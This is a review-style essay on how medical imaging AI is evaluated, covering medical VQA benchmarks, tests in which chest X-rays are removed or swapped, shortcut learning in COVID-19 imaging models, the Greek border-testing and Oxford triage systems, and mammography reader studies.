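According to Mishra and colleagues, most medical VQA models take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A digital chest X-ray is usually more than 2,000 pixels on each side, so it has to be shrunk to about a tenth of its width and height. A nodule 30 pixels wide would then be about three pixels wide. Some models accept larger images, up to 512 by 512 among those listed in the review.

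None of the reviewed models accepts multiple views of the same patient. Mishra and colleagues, citing the American College of Radiology, say that an accurate diagnosis needs at least two. That rule is too strict for chest X-rays in general, since hospitals often take a single view of patients who are too ill to stand. But for the smoker, a model given only the front view could miss a nodule that the radiologist would find in the side view.

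About 85% of the studies use classification, in which the model picks an answer from a fixed list. This makes scoring simple, but the model cannot report anything not on the list. Researchers often score models that write their own answers with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases an answer shares with the answer key. If the key has "large right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung) and the model writes "large left pleural effusion", three of the four words match, even though a doctor who relied on that answer might try to drain the wrong side.

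These counts describe a particular generation of models. Mishra and colleagues searched for studies published between September 2018 and September 2024 and excluded preprints, where much of the research on newer models first appears. About 87% of the models were trained on general images and text before medical data, and many were small systems built for a single dataset.

### What the clinician survey measured

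Mishra and colleagues also surveyed clinicians in India and Thailand. They report 50 respondents, but their percentages fit 47. With 50 people, every percentage would be an even whole number, but they report 29.8% (14 of 47) and 87.2% (41 of 47). The 22 surgeons, 15 radiologists and 10 physicians also add up to 47. The first question on the form was whether the person was willing to take part, so three people may have declined.

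According to the abstract, 29.8% of respondents consider current medical VQA systems highly useful, but the question was about the "potential role" of such systems in their daily practice. Only 8.5% used AI tools regularly, so few could have judged a current system from experience. The result is also more favourable than the abstract suggests, because another 57.4% chose the middle option, which means that 41 of the 47 respondents saw at least some use for the technology.

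The 87.2% has a similar problem. The abstract presents it as the share of clinicians concerned that systems lack patient history or domain knowledge, but the survey question was whether adding health records or specialist knowledge would be beneficial, and few clinicians would say no. Reportedly, 78.7% of respondents preferred several views, but that question was also leading, because one option was to prefer multiple views "for more accurate answers".

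The review also reports that 78.7% of the clinicians found basic questions trivial, but their only options were educational relevance, clinical relevance or both. The examples they saw included tumour size, which matters a great deal for treatment.

The survey's abstract reports that 89.4% of clinicians preferred a system that holds a dialogue, but the main text gives 51.1%. The 18 people who account for the difference may be those who chose "both types". The survey is reasonable evidence that these clinicians would welcome patient records and several views. It provides little evidence of how useful they would find any existing system, and fewer than a third of them were radiologists.

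### What radiologists said they would use

Yildirim and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Microsoft, got more specific answers by showing clinicians click-through sketches of four possible tools. They discussed the sketches in hour-long sessions with five radiologists and eight other clinicians from hospitals in the UK and the US. The participants were mostly senior and already familiar with AI, and they never used a working model.

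The clinicians were most enthusiastic about a summary of the patient's earlier images and reports. One intensive care doctor said that half his life went on chasing notes and pre-existing conditions. Summarizing the old reports would save time even if the tool could not interpret images. Another doctor would have been content with a red flag next to the old report worth opening.

Participants also wanted to search for similar cases from their own hospital. Images on the web often come from different scanners and different kinds of patients. Several wanted the software to show them examples and leave the conclusion to them, and none expected it to give an answer.

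Several clinicians rejected the chat format, which is the closest of the sketches to medical VQA. They had no time for a conversation and did not trust the answers to difficult questions. One said that if a doctor asked the software to confirm that an X-ray showed no small pneumothorax (air around the lung), it should reply that it could not. The clinicians' rejection of chat conflicts with the survey by Mishra and colleagues, in which half the respondents preferred dialogue. The difference may come from the countries or the professions, but the survey respondents may also have chosen dialogue without imagining how they would use it during a busy shift.

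The fourth tool would write a draft report for the radiologist to correct. Radiologists liked this idea, provided the drafts were nearly always right. Three said they would be willing to correct one report in ten, a fourth said five to ten in a hundred, and a trainee said three in ten.

A simple calculation shows why errors matter so much. If a correct draft saves 20 seconds and a wrong one costs an extra 60, the average saving with a share p of wrong drafts is

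20 × (1 − p) − 60 × p seconds.

This falls to zero when a quarter of the drafts are wrong. These times are invented, and most of the radiologists gave stricter limits. They may have been thinking of errors they would fail to notice, which the formula leaves out. They had also used software that made work for them. One recalled a dictation program that turned "abdominal viscera" into "animal viscera".

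Drafts could also change how radiologists think about a case. When reading a human trainee's draft, one radiologist on the team looks at the image before the trainee's conclusion, while another reads the conclusion first and decides whether she agrees. Most experiments on AI advice make participants look at the case before the advice, but a hospital that shows the draft next to the image lets the radiologist choose.

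The time saved would depend on the type of scan. One participant, who reads an X-ray in ten seconds, had little time to save, although he said that dictating the report was tiring. Participants expected more benefit for CT scans and for parts of the body outside their specialty. The trainee would still have searched the whole image himself, and expected to save time only on the wording. Radiologists preferred short bullet points for the findings, and some wanted to keep writing the impression themselves, which one called the "doctor bit". A click-through sketch cannot show how much time they would actually save, or how many errors they would miss when a draft looked finished.

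### How frontier models score on radiology images

Most of the models in Mishra and colleagues' review are much weaker than the leading AI companies' general-purpose models, which can also read images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of these general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 30%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29%.

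This comparison went out of date quickly. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports a test of Google's next model on the same private cases, with the same prompt and scoring. The new model scored above the trainees' 45%, while its predecessor had scored 29%. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The cases are also deliberately unusual, so the benchmark is an extreme form of enriched set. A low score on it does not show how a model would do on routine X-rays, and with only 50 cases, a difference of a few points means little.

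The second version of the test, from 2026, has 200 cases and was run on 16 models. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Many models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence. This matters for draft reports because radiologists in the study by Yildirim and colleagues wanted to use confidence scores to decide which findings to check or delete. One said he would remove a finding he was unsure about if the model's confidence was only 56%.

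### Removing the image

A high score on an image test does not prove that a model used the image. On questions from the Japanese radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. Exam questions often describe the patient, so a good doctor could also answer some of them without seeing the images.

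Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, made this comparison for four frontier models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. They asked the questions as usual but left out the images and did not mention that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer. This ratio overstates the problem because models can also get answers right by guessing. The VQA-RAD questions in this test all have yes/no answers, so a model that scored 75% with the images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them.

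MedXpertQA-MM is a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions. Its answers are harder to guess because each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right on average. The figures below are calculated from the counts that Asadi and colleagues report for three models on this set.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
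| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |

All three models scored well above chance without seeing the images, so the questions themselves contain many clues to the answers. But Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly more from the images (39.9 points) than it scored without them. This does not fit Asadi and colleagues' statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. The counts come from a later step of the study and may be from separate runs.

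ReXVQA is a newer dataset of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions and answers. On the private test questions, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options evidently contains patterns that point to the right answer. Unlike the model, the radiologists had not studied more than half a million practice questions, so the comparison shows a flaw in the test, not that the model knows any radiology.

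Asadi and colleagues proposed repairing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 41.1%. The lower scores are hard to interpret because deleting the questions a model guesses correctly leaves the ones it guesses wrong, which biases the test against the models. On a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the same treatment, below the 20% expected by chance. Asadi and colleagues say that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models with one another.

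Removing the image also tests whether a model detects that it is missing. *CheXthought* (2026) asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one, and every model reported abnormalities every time. If an upload failed in a hospital, a radiologist would ask for the image, but a model might produce an ordinary-looking report of a disease it had made up.

### Swapping the image

Neither result shows that a model ignores images when it has them. A better test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. In a version of this test, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) replaced the original image with one of a disease listed among the wrong options. Some models stuck with a plausible answer that was now incorrect.

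Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this systematically with eight systems whose trained models are publicly available. Most of their 2,548 yes/no questions were about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. For those questions, they swapped in another patient's X-ray that had either the same correct answer or the opposite one. A model that had been right should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

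Google's Gemma 4 26B changed about 22% of its correct answers after the first kind of swap and 54% after the second. The difference shows that it was clearly using the image, but it kept nearly half of its answers when the new X-ray contradicted them. Mistral Small 4 changed 14% and 15%, so some of its answers changed with a new image, but what the image showed made almost no difference. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question.

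Ordinary accuracy hid these differences. A language model that never received the images scored 55.3% on the whole set, higher than both Mistral Small 4 and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions, but every finding was present in that group, so answering "yes" each time would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. On questions that needed the image, Gemma 4 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%.

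Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases were right 86% and 82% of the time, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Some of the radiologists' "errors" may be disagreements with an answer key derived from other radiologists' reports. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better. Lotfinia and colleagues also found that the systems' confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the part of the image that a radiologist had marked, so a reader could not use a confidence score to judge whether the system had used the right part of the image.

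Some models do detect a missing image. Gemma 4 declined to answer any question about a finding when it received no image, and when given a photograph of a cat, it often replied that it could not answer because the image did not show a chest.

### History and earlier images

Some of the criticism of medical VQA applies mainly to its early datasets. Medical-Diff-VQA pairs a current chest X-ray with an earlier one and has questions about what has changed, which a radiologist would want to know about the smoker's nodule. MIMIC-CXR-VQA can be combined with patients' health records. Although its wording can make answers guessable, ReXVQA covers more useful questions than the early datasets did, including where an abnormality is and which diagnoses could explain it. *CheXthought* recorded clinicians' reasoning about chest X-rays and where they looked, and tested models on series of images taken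 over time.

Models have also changed. In 2023, some of Yildirim's co-authors at Microsoft published BioViL-T, which learns from a patient's successive X-rays. *Expert-level vision-language foundation model for real-world radiology and comprehensive evaluation* (2024) introduces RadFound, a radiology model designed to take several images at once. So Mishra and colleagues' finding that no model accepts several views holds for the studies they reviewed but not for the whole field. Evaluation has improved less. In *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026) still list the lack of standard measures based on clinical needs among the main problems, along with scarce data and the computing power that three-dimensional scans require.

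Patient history seems to help models as it helps radiologists, who should look harder for a tumour if they know that the patient smokes. In RadVisDial, a model's answers became more accurate when it was given the patient's medical history. But history also gives a model more text from which to guess the answer without using the image. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier research in which models scored higher on medical image challenges when the case description was more informative. The more closely a dataset resembles a real request form, the more important it is to check that changing the X-ray changes the model's answer.

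## COVID-19 imaging papers and hospital practice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of papers on AI models for reading chest images, but hospitals used very few of the models. Lai and colleagues likened this to the gap between experiments on AI advice and real decisions. Reviewers have examined the COVID-19 papers far more closely than the experiments, so it is possible to say what went wrong and whether the comparison holds.

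The papers were based on the reasonable idea that if software could recognise COVID-19 on a chest X-ray or CT scan, a hospital could separate infected patients from the others while it waited for test results. The standard test, PCR, detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. Test supplies were short in early 2020, and a laboratory could take a day to return a result, while an X-ray takes minutes.

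### From 2,212 papers to 62

In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues, a team led by the University of Cambridge, published the review that Lai and colleagues had in mind. They looked for every paper or preprint from January to early October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans.

| Stage of the review | Papers left |
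|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant on a full reading | 320 |
| Documented well enough to appraise | 62 |
| Of potential clinical use | 0 |

Most of the 2,212 search results were about something else, so they do not represent 2,212 failed models. The University of Cambridge exaggerated to a lesser degree when it said in a press release that none of more than 300 models was suitable for patients. The reviewers appraised only 62 papers in detail and dropped the other 258, mainly for leaving out information needed to repeat the work. In 61% of the rejected deep-learning papers, the researchers did not properly explain how they chose the final model, and in 58% they did not explain how they prepared the images. The reviewers said that excluding a paper was not a judgement on its quality, and that they had excluded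 several good papers from leading journals this way.

The remaining 62 papers were therefore among the best documented, but 55 of them had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Bias here means a study flaw that probably makes the model look better than it is. The other seven papers did not give enough information to rule out bias.

### Faults in the data and the tests

About half of the 62 papers used public collections of images. Many of the collections accepted uploads from anyone, with no guarantee that the patient had COVID-19. People then merged collections and republished them under new names, creating what the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such dataset combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. If a researcher splits a dataset like this at random, copies of the same X-ray may end up in both the training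 and test images. The model can then classify the test copy correctly because it has memorised the training copy.

Sixteen papers took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia patients aged one to five, and often did not mention the patients' ages. The COVID-19 images came mostly from adults. A small child's chest looks different from an adult's, so a model could score very well just by telling children from adults. In an adult hospital ward, the same model might report COVID-19 in everyone.

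Many datasets were also small. The reviewers could count the training images for 32 diagnostic models, and 19 of these had fewer than 2,000. Only six of the 32 papers tested a model on more than 1,000 images. Chance can greatly affect the result of a small test. For example, if a model detects 48 of 50 infected patients, its measured sensitivity is 96%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 87% to 99%.

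The most useful check was an external test, which uses images from a different source than the training images. Forty-eight of the 62 papers had only an internal test, in which the training and test images come from the same source. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these was mislabeled because its test dataset included two collections also used for training.

Researchers often compared these models with PCR while also using PCR results as the correct answers. Even a well-run test of this kind could not have supported hopes that a model would be more accurate than PCR, because it counted every disagreement as the model's error, including when the model detected an infection that PCR had missed.

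### Shortcut learning

A model that tells children from adults instead of detecting disease has learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* how COVID-19 models learn shortcuts. They trained models using the same methods as several well-known papers, then tried to identify which parts of an X-ray the models used.

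DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the usual way, by taking positive and negative images from separate sources. Other researchers had collected the 408 COVID-19 images from websites and the figures of scientific papers, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one hospital in the United States. DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case" confounding, because anything that differs between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a model can get a perfect score by recognising where an image came from.

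DeGrave and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. They also built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, then tested models trained on each dataset on images from the other. They report an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the sources the models were trained on. On the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 for models trained on one dataset and 0.70 for models trained on the other.

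The models' advantage over guessing fell by about half, which a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School reported as accuracy falling by half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 reduced that advantage from 0.49 to 0.26. A model with an AUC of 0.76 still ranks most pairs of patients correctly, but hospital staff who had read the original paper would expect almost no mistakes.

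The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, since its positive and negative images came from the same region. But models trained on it did just as badly elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The models apparently learned these differences.

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the small letter that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right. Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers also edited the images. In one test, they swapped the letters between the X-rays of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The model's estimated probability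 of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the uninfected patient. It stayed above 98% for the infected patient, so the model was not using the letter alone. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the estimate.

Two other possible explanations do not seem to account for the drop in performance. Large models may be more prone to shortcuts, but simpler ones did no better. The Spanish hospitals also counted patients as positive based on a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal, which would make the task harder for any model. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

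In an earlier experiment that the Cambridge reviewers cite, other researchers cut the lungs out of the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. One of DeGrave's models achieved a similar AUC, 0.70, on a new dataset with the lungs in place, although the two tests used different images.

An external test can miss some shortcuts. In both of DeGrave's datasets, infected patients' position in the X-ray differed from that of uninfected patients in a similar way, so a model that relied on position would keep some of its score in a new hospital. A model might also detect a patient's sex from the X-ray and base its predictions partly on that if more men than women were infected. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.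 That is plausible, but they could not measure the share directly.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with PCR and hospitals worry about liability. At least one of the models the team criticised, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care or only for research.

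### Prediction models of other kinds

Researchers also rushed to build covid-19 models that used data other than images, such as age, symptoms and blood tests. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed models of every kind in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and kept updating the review until 2022. A notice of the third update, *Update to living systematic review on prediction models*, reports that quality was gradually improving but that every model still had a high or unclear risk of bias. The reviewers first found models with a low risk of bias in the final version.

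| Version of the review | Models or validations appraised | Low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| First update (papers up to April 2020) | 66 | 0 |
| Third update (2021) | 232 | 0 |
| Final version (papers up to February 2021) | 606 | 29 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because only seven of the 29 are new models, out of 381 new models in total. Four of those seven come from a single British project, QCovid, which estimated the general population's risk of hospital admission and death. The other 22 are tests of existing models, all from one study of 411 patients at one British centre.

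In the final version, Wynants and colleagues counted 125 diagnostic models, 75 of which used medical images, but did not appraise them again because ordinary tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. By then, many of the imaging models had probably lost their original purpose, even if they could have been fixed.

The most common problem among the 606 was statistical. Two thirds had too few patients. Half of the newly developed models used data from 414 patients or fewer, and typically only about 74 patients had the outcome the model was supposed to predict. A quarter of the 606 had a low risk of bias in everything except the analysis, so their data were adequate and better statistics could have avoided the problem.

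Wynants and colleagues judged the studies' methods and did not run the models. A rating of high risk of bias therefore predicts that a model will do worse in practice, and some of the models may have worked. But the few good external tests support the reviewers' pessimism. The C index (equal to the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) ranged from 0.56 to 0.78 in those tests, while the median reported for models that predicted patients' outcomes was 0.81.

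In the study of 411 patients, NEWS2, a general warning score from before the pandemic, was one of the two best predictors of deterioration. It uses simple observations such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. REMS, another older score, was one of the two best predictors of death. This evidence comes from a single centre, but it suggests that a hospital would have lost very little by keeping its old scores and ignoring the new models.

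### What clinicians needed

Good statistics would not have made a model useful if its developers had chosen the wrong question. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* (Born, Beymer and colleagues, 2021) compared what AI researchers worked on with what doctors did. The team, which included IBM researchers and practising clinicians, reviewed 463 papers from 2020.

Of the COVID-19 imaging papers reviewed, 72% were about diagnosis. American guidelines did not recommend imaging as a routine test for COVID-19, partly because early infections may not show in the lungs and partly because moving patients through a scanner can spread the virus. Doctors mainly used images for patients who were getting worse, or to sort patients where tests were scarce. Help in judging how severe a case was, or whether the patient would need a ventilator, would have been more useful to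 them than help with diagnosis. Only 6% of the papers were about predicting what would happen to a patient.

Born and colleagues also point to a mismatch in the type of image. Half of the AI papers were about X-rays, while only 10% of clinical papers on lung imaging were about X-rays and 84% were about CT. This is weaker evidence than the mismatch in tasks, because counting clinical papers does not show what clinicians used every day. Born and colleagues say that X-rays were the most widely used imaging for COVID-19 patients worldwide, and that hospitals often followed a patient's progress with X-rays instead of CT.

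Born and colleagues rated 12 papers as highly mature, whereas the Cambridge reviewers found none of potential clinical use. The teams covered somewhat different papers and used different standards. Born and colleagues added up each paper's marks in five categories, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. The Cambridge team looked for any serious risk of bias.

Hospitals had installed two of the 12 systems. One looked for COVID-19 on CT scans and was running in 16 hospitals within four weeks. The other measured how much of the lungs was clouded. Its developers built it in ten days, using fewer than 200 scans, and connected it to the hospital's normal workflow. Some imaging models therefore did reach practice, although installing them does not show that patients did better.

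Born and colleagues explain the mismatch by arguing that the choice of task was "critically driven by the availability of annotated data". A label that records only whether a patient has COVID-19 takes little work to produce, and anyone could download X-rays that already had one. Training a model to measure severity may require radiologists to outline the diseased areas on each scan. Almost 70% of the papers used public databases, which typically covered no more than a few hundred patients and included little information about them. The papers on severity and prognosis scored higher for maturity than those on diagnosis, perhaps because researchers needed a hospital's help to study severity and prognosis.

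### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece had too few tests for all its incoming travellers. It could test about 17% of the estimated 41,830 households that arrived in or passed through the country each day (Medical Xpress, 2021). Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta describe in *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System* how they worked with the Greek government on Eva, a program that chose which travellers to test.

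Eva had data on each traveller's country, region, age and gender. It used recent test results to estimate how common infection was among different types of traveller, and gave more tests to the types with higher estimates. It also reserved some tests for types it had little data on because, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* puts it, "today's testing decisions determine tomorrow's data". If Eva had tested only travellers from places that already looked risky, it could have missed an outbreak starting elsewhere.

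According to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. The fairer comparison is with rules based on each country's published infection figures, which many governments could have used instead. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many of these travellers as those rules would have. Both figures are estimates, because Greece did not run the other policies alongside Eva.

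Eva chose which travellers to test, which was closer to automation than to decision support. But it also gave officials early warnings about countries where infections seemed to be rising, and the government decided whether to require a negative test before travel. Nature Asia reports that these warnings kept out an estimated 6.7% more infected travellers in the peak season.

### Emergency triage in Oxford

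Hospitals in Oxford had to decide where to put emergency patients before their PCR results came back. Misplacing a patient could spread COVID-19 on an ordinary ward or expose an uninfected patient to it in a COVID-19 area. Lateral flow swab tests gave results within about an hour but missed many infections.

*Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models called CURIAL that use blood tests and vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate. Emergency departments already collect these from most patients. The first version also used blood gas and clotting tests, but the team dropped them because they added little and not every hospital does them routinely. The fastest version, CURIAL-Rapide, needs only vital signs and a blood count, which a machine in the emergency department can produce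 in ten minutes.

The team tested the models on 72,223 patients at four groups of hospitals, three of which had supplied no training data. CURIAL-Rapide's AUC was much lower than the 0.99 that an X-ray model could reach on its own data, but it was consistent, between 0.84 and 0.85 at all four groups. The model also raised many false alarms. In Portsmouth, it detected 83.5% of infected patients but flagged more than a third of uninfected patients.

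The designers allowed for this by combining the model with the rapid swab. They proposed sending patients with a positive swab straight to a COVID-19 area, and patients with a negative swab but a positive result from the model to a separate area to wait for PCR. Only patients with two negative results would go to an ordinary ward. In past records from Oxford, the swab alone missed 43 of every 100 infected patients, and the combination missed 12. The combination can never miss more infections than the swab alone, so the main risk is that too many uninfected patients end up waiting for PCR.

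Soltan and colleagues then tried CURIAL-Rapide in an Oxford emergency department from February to May 2021. The median time from arrival to result was 45 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for the swab and more than seven and a half hours for PCR. This is good evidence about speed, which the pilot was mainly designed to measure.

The pilot provides much less evidence about accuracy, because infections had become rare. Only ten of the 436 patients who had a PCR test were positive. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% fits seven correct results out of eight, so two of the ten probably had no usable result from the model. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 98%. Of the patients the model cleared, 99.7% were uninfected, but so were 97.7% of all the patients with a PCR result, so clearing everyone without using the model would have been right nearly as often.

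Of the patients doctors sent to the COVID-19 area, 53 later tested negative. The model had correctly cleared 31 of them, though they still went there. The pilot therefore suggests how many people the model might keep out of a risky area, but it did not measure how doctors' decisions would change if they relied on the model.

### What the designers did differently

Both teams started with a decision that people already had to make many times a day with too little information. They used data that would be available at the time of the decision, from the same kind of people the system would later assess. They also compared their systems with what people would otherwise have done, such as testing travellers at random or relying on a rapid swab. By contrast, many of the imaging papers compared a model only with the correct answers in a dataset.

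PCR results also helped, because they soon showed which predictions were right. Eva learned from these results as they arrived, so it could adapt when infections moved to a new country. Most of the imaging models were trained once, on a fixed set of images. The Greek team also had local expertise. Bastani and Drakopoulos wrote *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* with colleagues including several Greek epidemiologists and doctors.

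Some of the difference may come from the task rather than the design. Neither system used images, and even a carefully designed imaging model could not detect COVID-19 in lungs that the virus had not yet affected. The evidence for both systems also comes largely from their developers.

### Whether medical AI papers have improved

Later datasets seem to have fewer of the crudest faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each test for one kind of shortcut in a set of X-rays. In COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, the models detected differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the diagnosis. They detected neither shortcut in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. One of the three was the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave's positive images, so a dataset can pass this check and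 still cause problems when someone combines it with images from elsewhere.

Some development has become more collaborative. *A deep learning-based application for COVID-19 diagnosis on CT* (2023) presents a system built by 20 institutions in seven European countries. Three years after the pandemic began, its developers still had to leave the system's effect on radiologists' accuracy and speed to future research.

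Shortcuts remain a problem beyond COVID-19. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents software for finding faults in large sets of X-rays before anyone trains a model on them, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. Some of the newer models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested in 2026 had a similar weakness, keeping their answers when the X-ray no longer supported them. These two examples do not show whether the average medical AI paper has improved, but they suggest that models still learn shortcuts and that researchers now have better tools for finding them than in 2020.

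### How far the parallel holds

The COVID-19 papers and the experiments on AI advice had different flaws. Lai and colleagues were worried about the subjects, consequences and context of experiments on people. In most of the COVID-19 papers, nobody made a decision with the model's help, and the flaws were in the images, labels and tests. Recruiting experienced radiologists would not have fixed a dataset that compared adults with children. Adding an external dataset, which could help with flaws of that kind, would not make online participants in an advice experiment decide like judges.

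Duplicates, shortcuts and small samples nearly always make a model look better than it is, so a reader can safely assume that its true accuracy is lower than reported. An experiment with online participants, however, could either overestimate or underestimate how much professionals would rely on an AI. Participants may rely on it more because they know less about the task, or they may pay less attention to its advice because nothing depends on their answers.

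COVID-19 models were also much easier to check than experiments on AI advice. DeGrave and colleagues needed only public images and about five hours of computing for each model they trained. Checking an experiment takes a field study, which can last years. This may be why reviewers could reject the models so quickly and confidently.

Most of the imaging models never reached clinical practice, so there are no results from use to compare with their test results. Although COVID-19 is a good example of wasted research, it therefore provides little evidence on how much performance changes when clinicians start using a system.

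The parallel is closest in how researchers chose their problems. Many worked on diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays because labelled X-rays were available, just as others had people predict re-arrest or income because well-known datasets contained the answers. Choosing convenient data was not a fault in itself. CURIAL's designers did so too, but their data was easy for the hospital to get within an hour of a patient's arrival, while the X-ray collections were convenient only for the researchers.

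## Computer-aided mammography in test sets and in screening programmes

Software for reading mammograms, unlike the COVID-19 imaging models, has a long record in tests and in practice. Detection software has been sold in the United States since 1998, and researchers have compared how radiologists read the same images at work and in experiments.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, usually with two views of each side. Screening programmes offer it at regular intervals to women without symptoms. The radiologist either returns a woman to routine screening or recalls her for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most European programmes use two. Screening finds cancer in about four to seven of every 1,000 women screened. Programmes also count interval cancers, which are those found between screening rounds,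 to judge how much screening misses.

### Reading the same mammograms at work and in a test

Reader studies are useful only if radiologists read test images much as they read real ones. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The "laboratory" effect*. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both groups of images contained far more cancers than usual. The researchers compared the radiologists' new recall decisions with the original clinical ones. The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

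Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) got a more reassuring result in *Screening Mammography*. Ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. Five did this twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with the same equipment. The other five read in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms.

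Soh and colleagues measured how well the new decisions agreed with the clinical ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.72 in the workplace, 0.73 in the laboratory and 0.69 without earlier images. Another group of readers, who read one set twice under identical conditions, scored 0.77, which is about the most that could be expected. Reading in the laboratory instead of the workplace made almost no difference. Removing the earlier images seems to have lowered agreement a little, although different readers worked without them.

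Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, the reverse of what Gur and colleagues found, but the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that the radiologists in the earlier study had higher sensitivity in the clinic because they had detection software there but not in the laboratory. That may be part of the explanation, but evidence from American practice, described below, suggests that such software did little to improve radiologists' accuracy.

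The way Soh and colleagues chose the images may matter more. They planned each set to include ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, though five of the readers had not missed enough. Clinical sensitivity within the sets was thus roughly half, well below the readers' usual rate. A reader who missed a cancer on a bad day will often see it the second time, so sensitivity would probably rise on any rereading, wherever it took place, because of regression to the mean. The apparent inflation is therefore weak evidence that tests overstate radiologists' performance.

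### Test scores and clinical records

A reader study can also be accurate for a group of readers but inaccurate for individuals within it. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared the test scores of 83 American radiologists with their records in practice. Average sensitivity was 87% in practice and 69% on the test, and average specificity was 91% in practice and 74% on the test.

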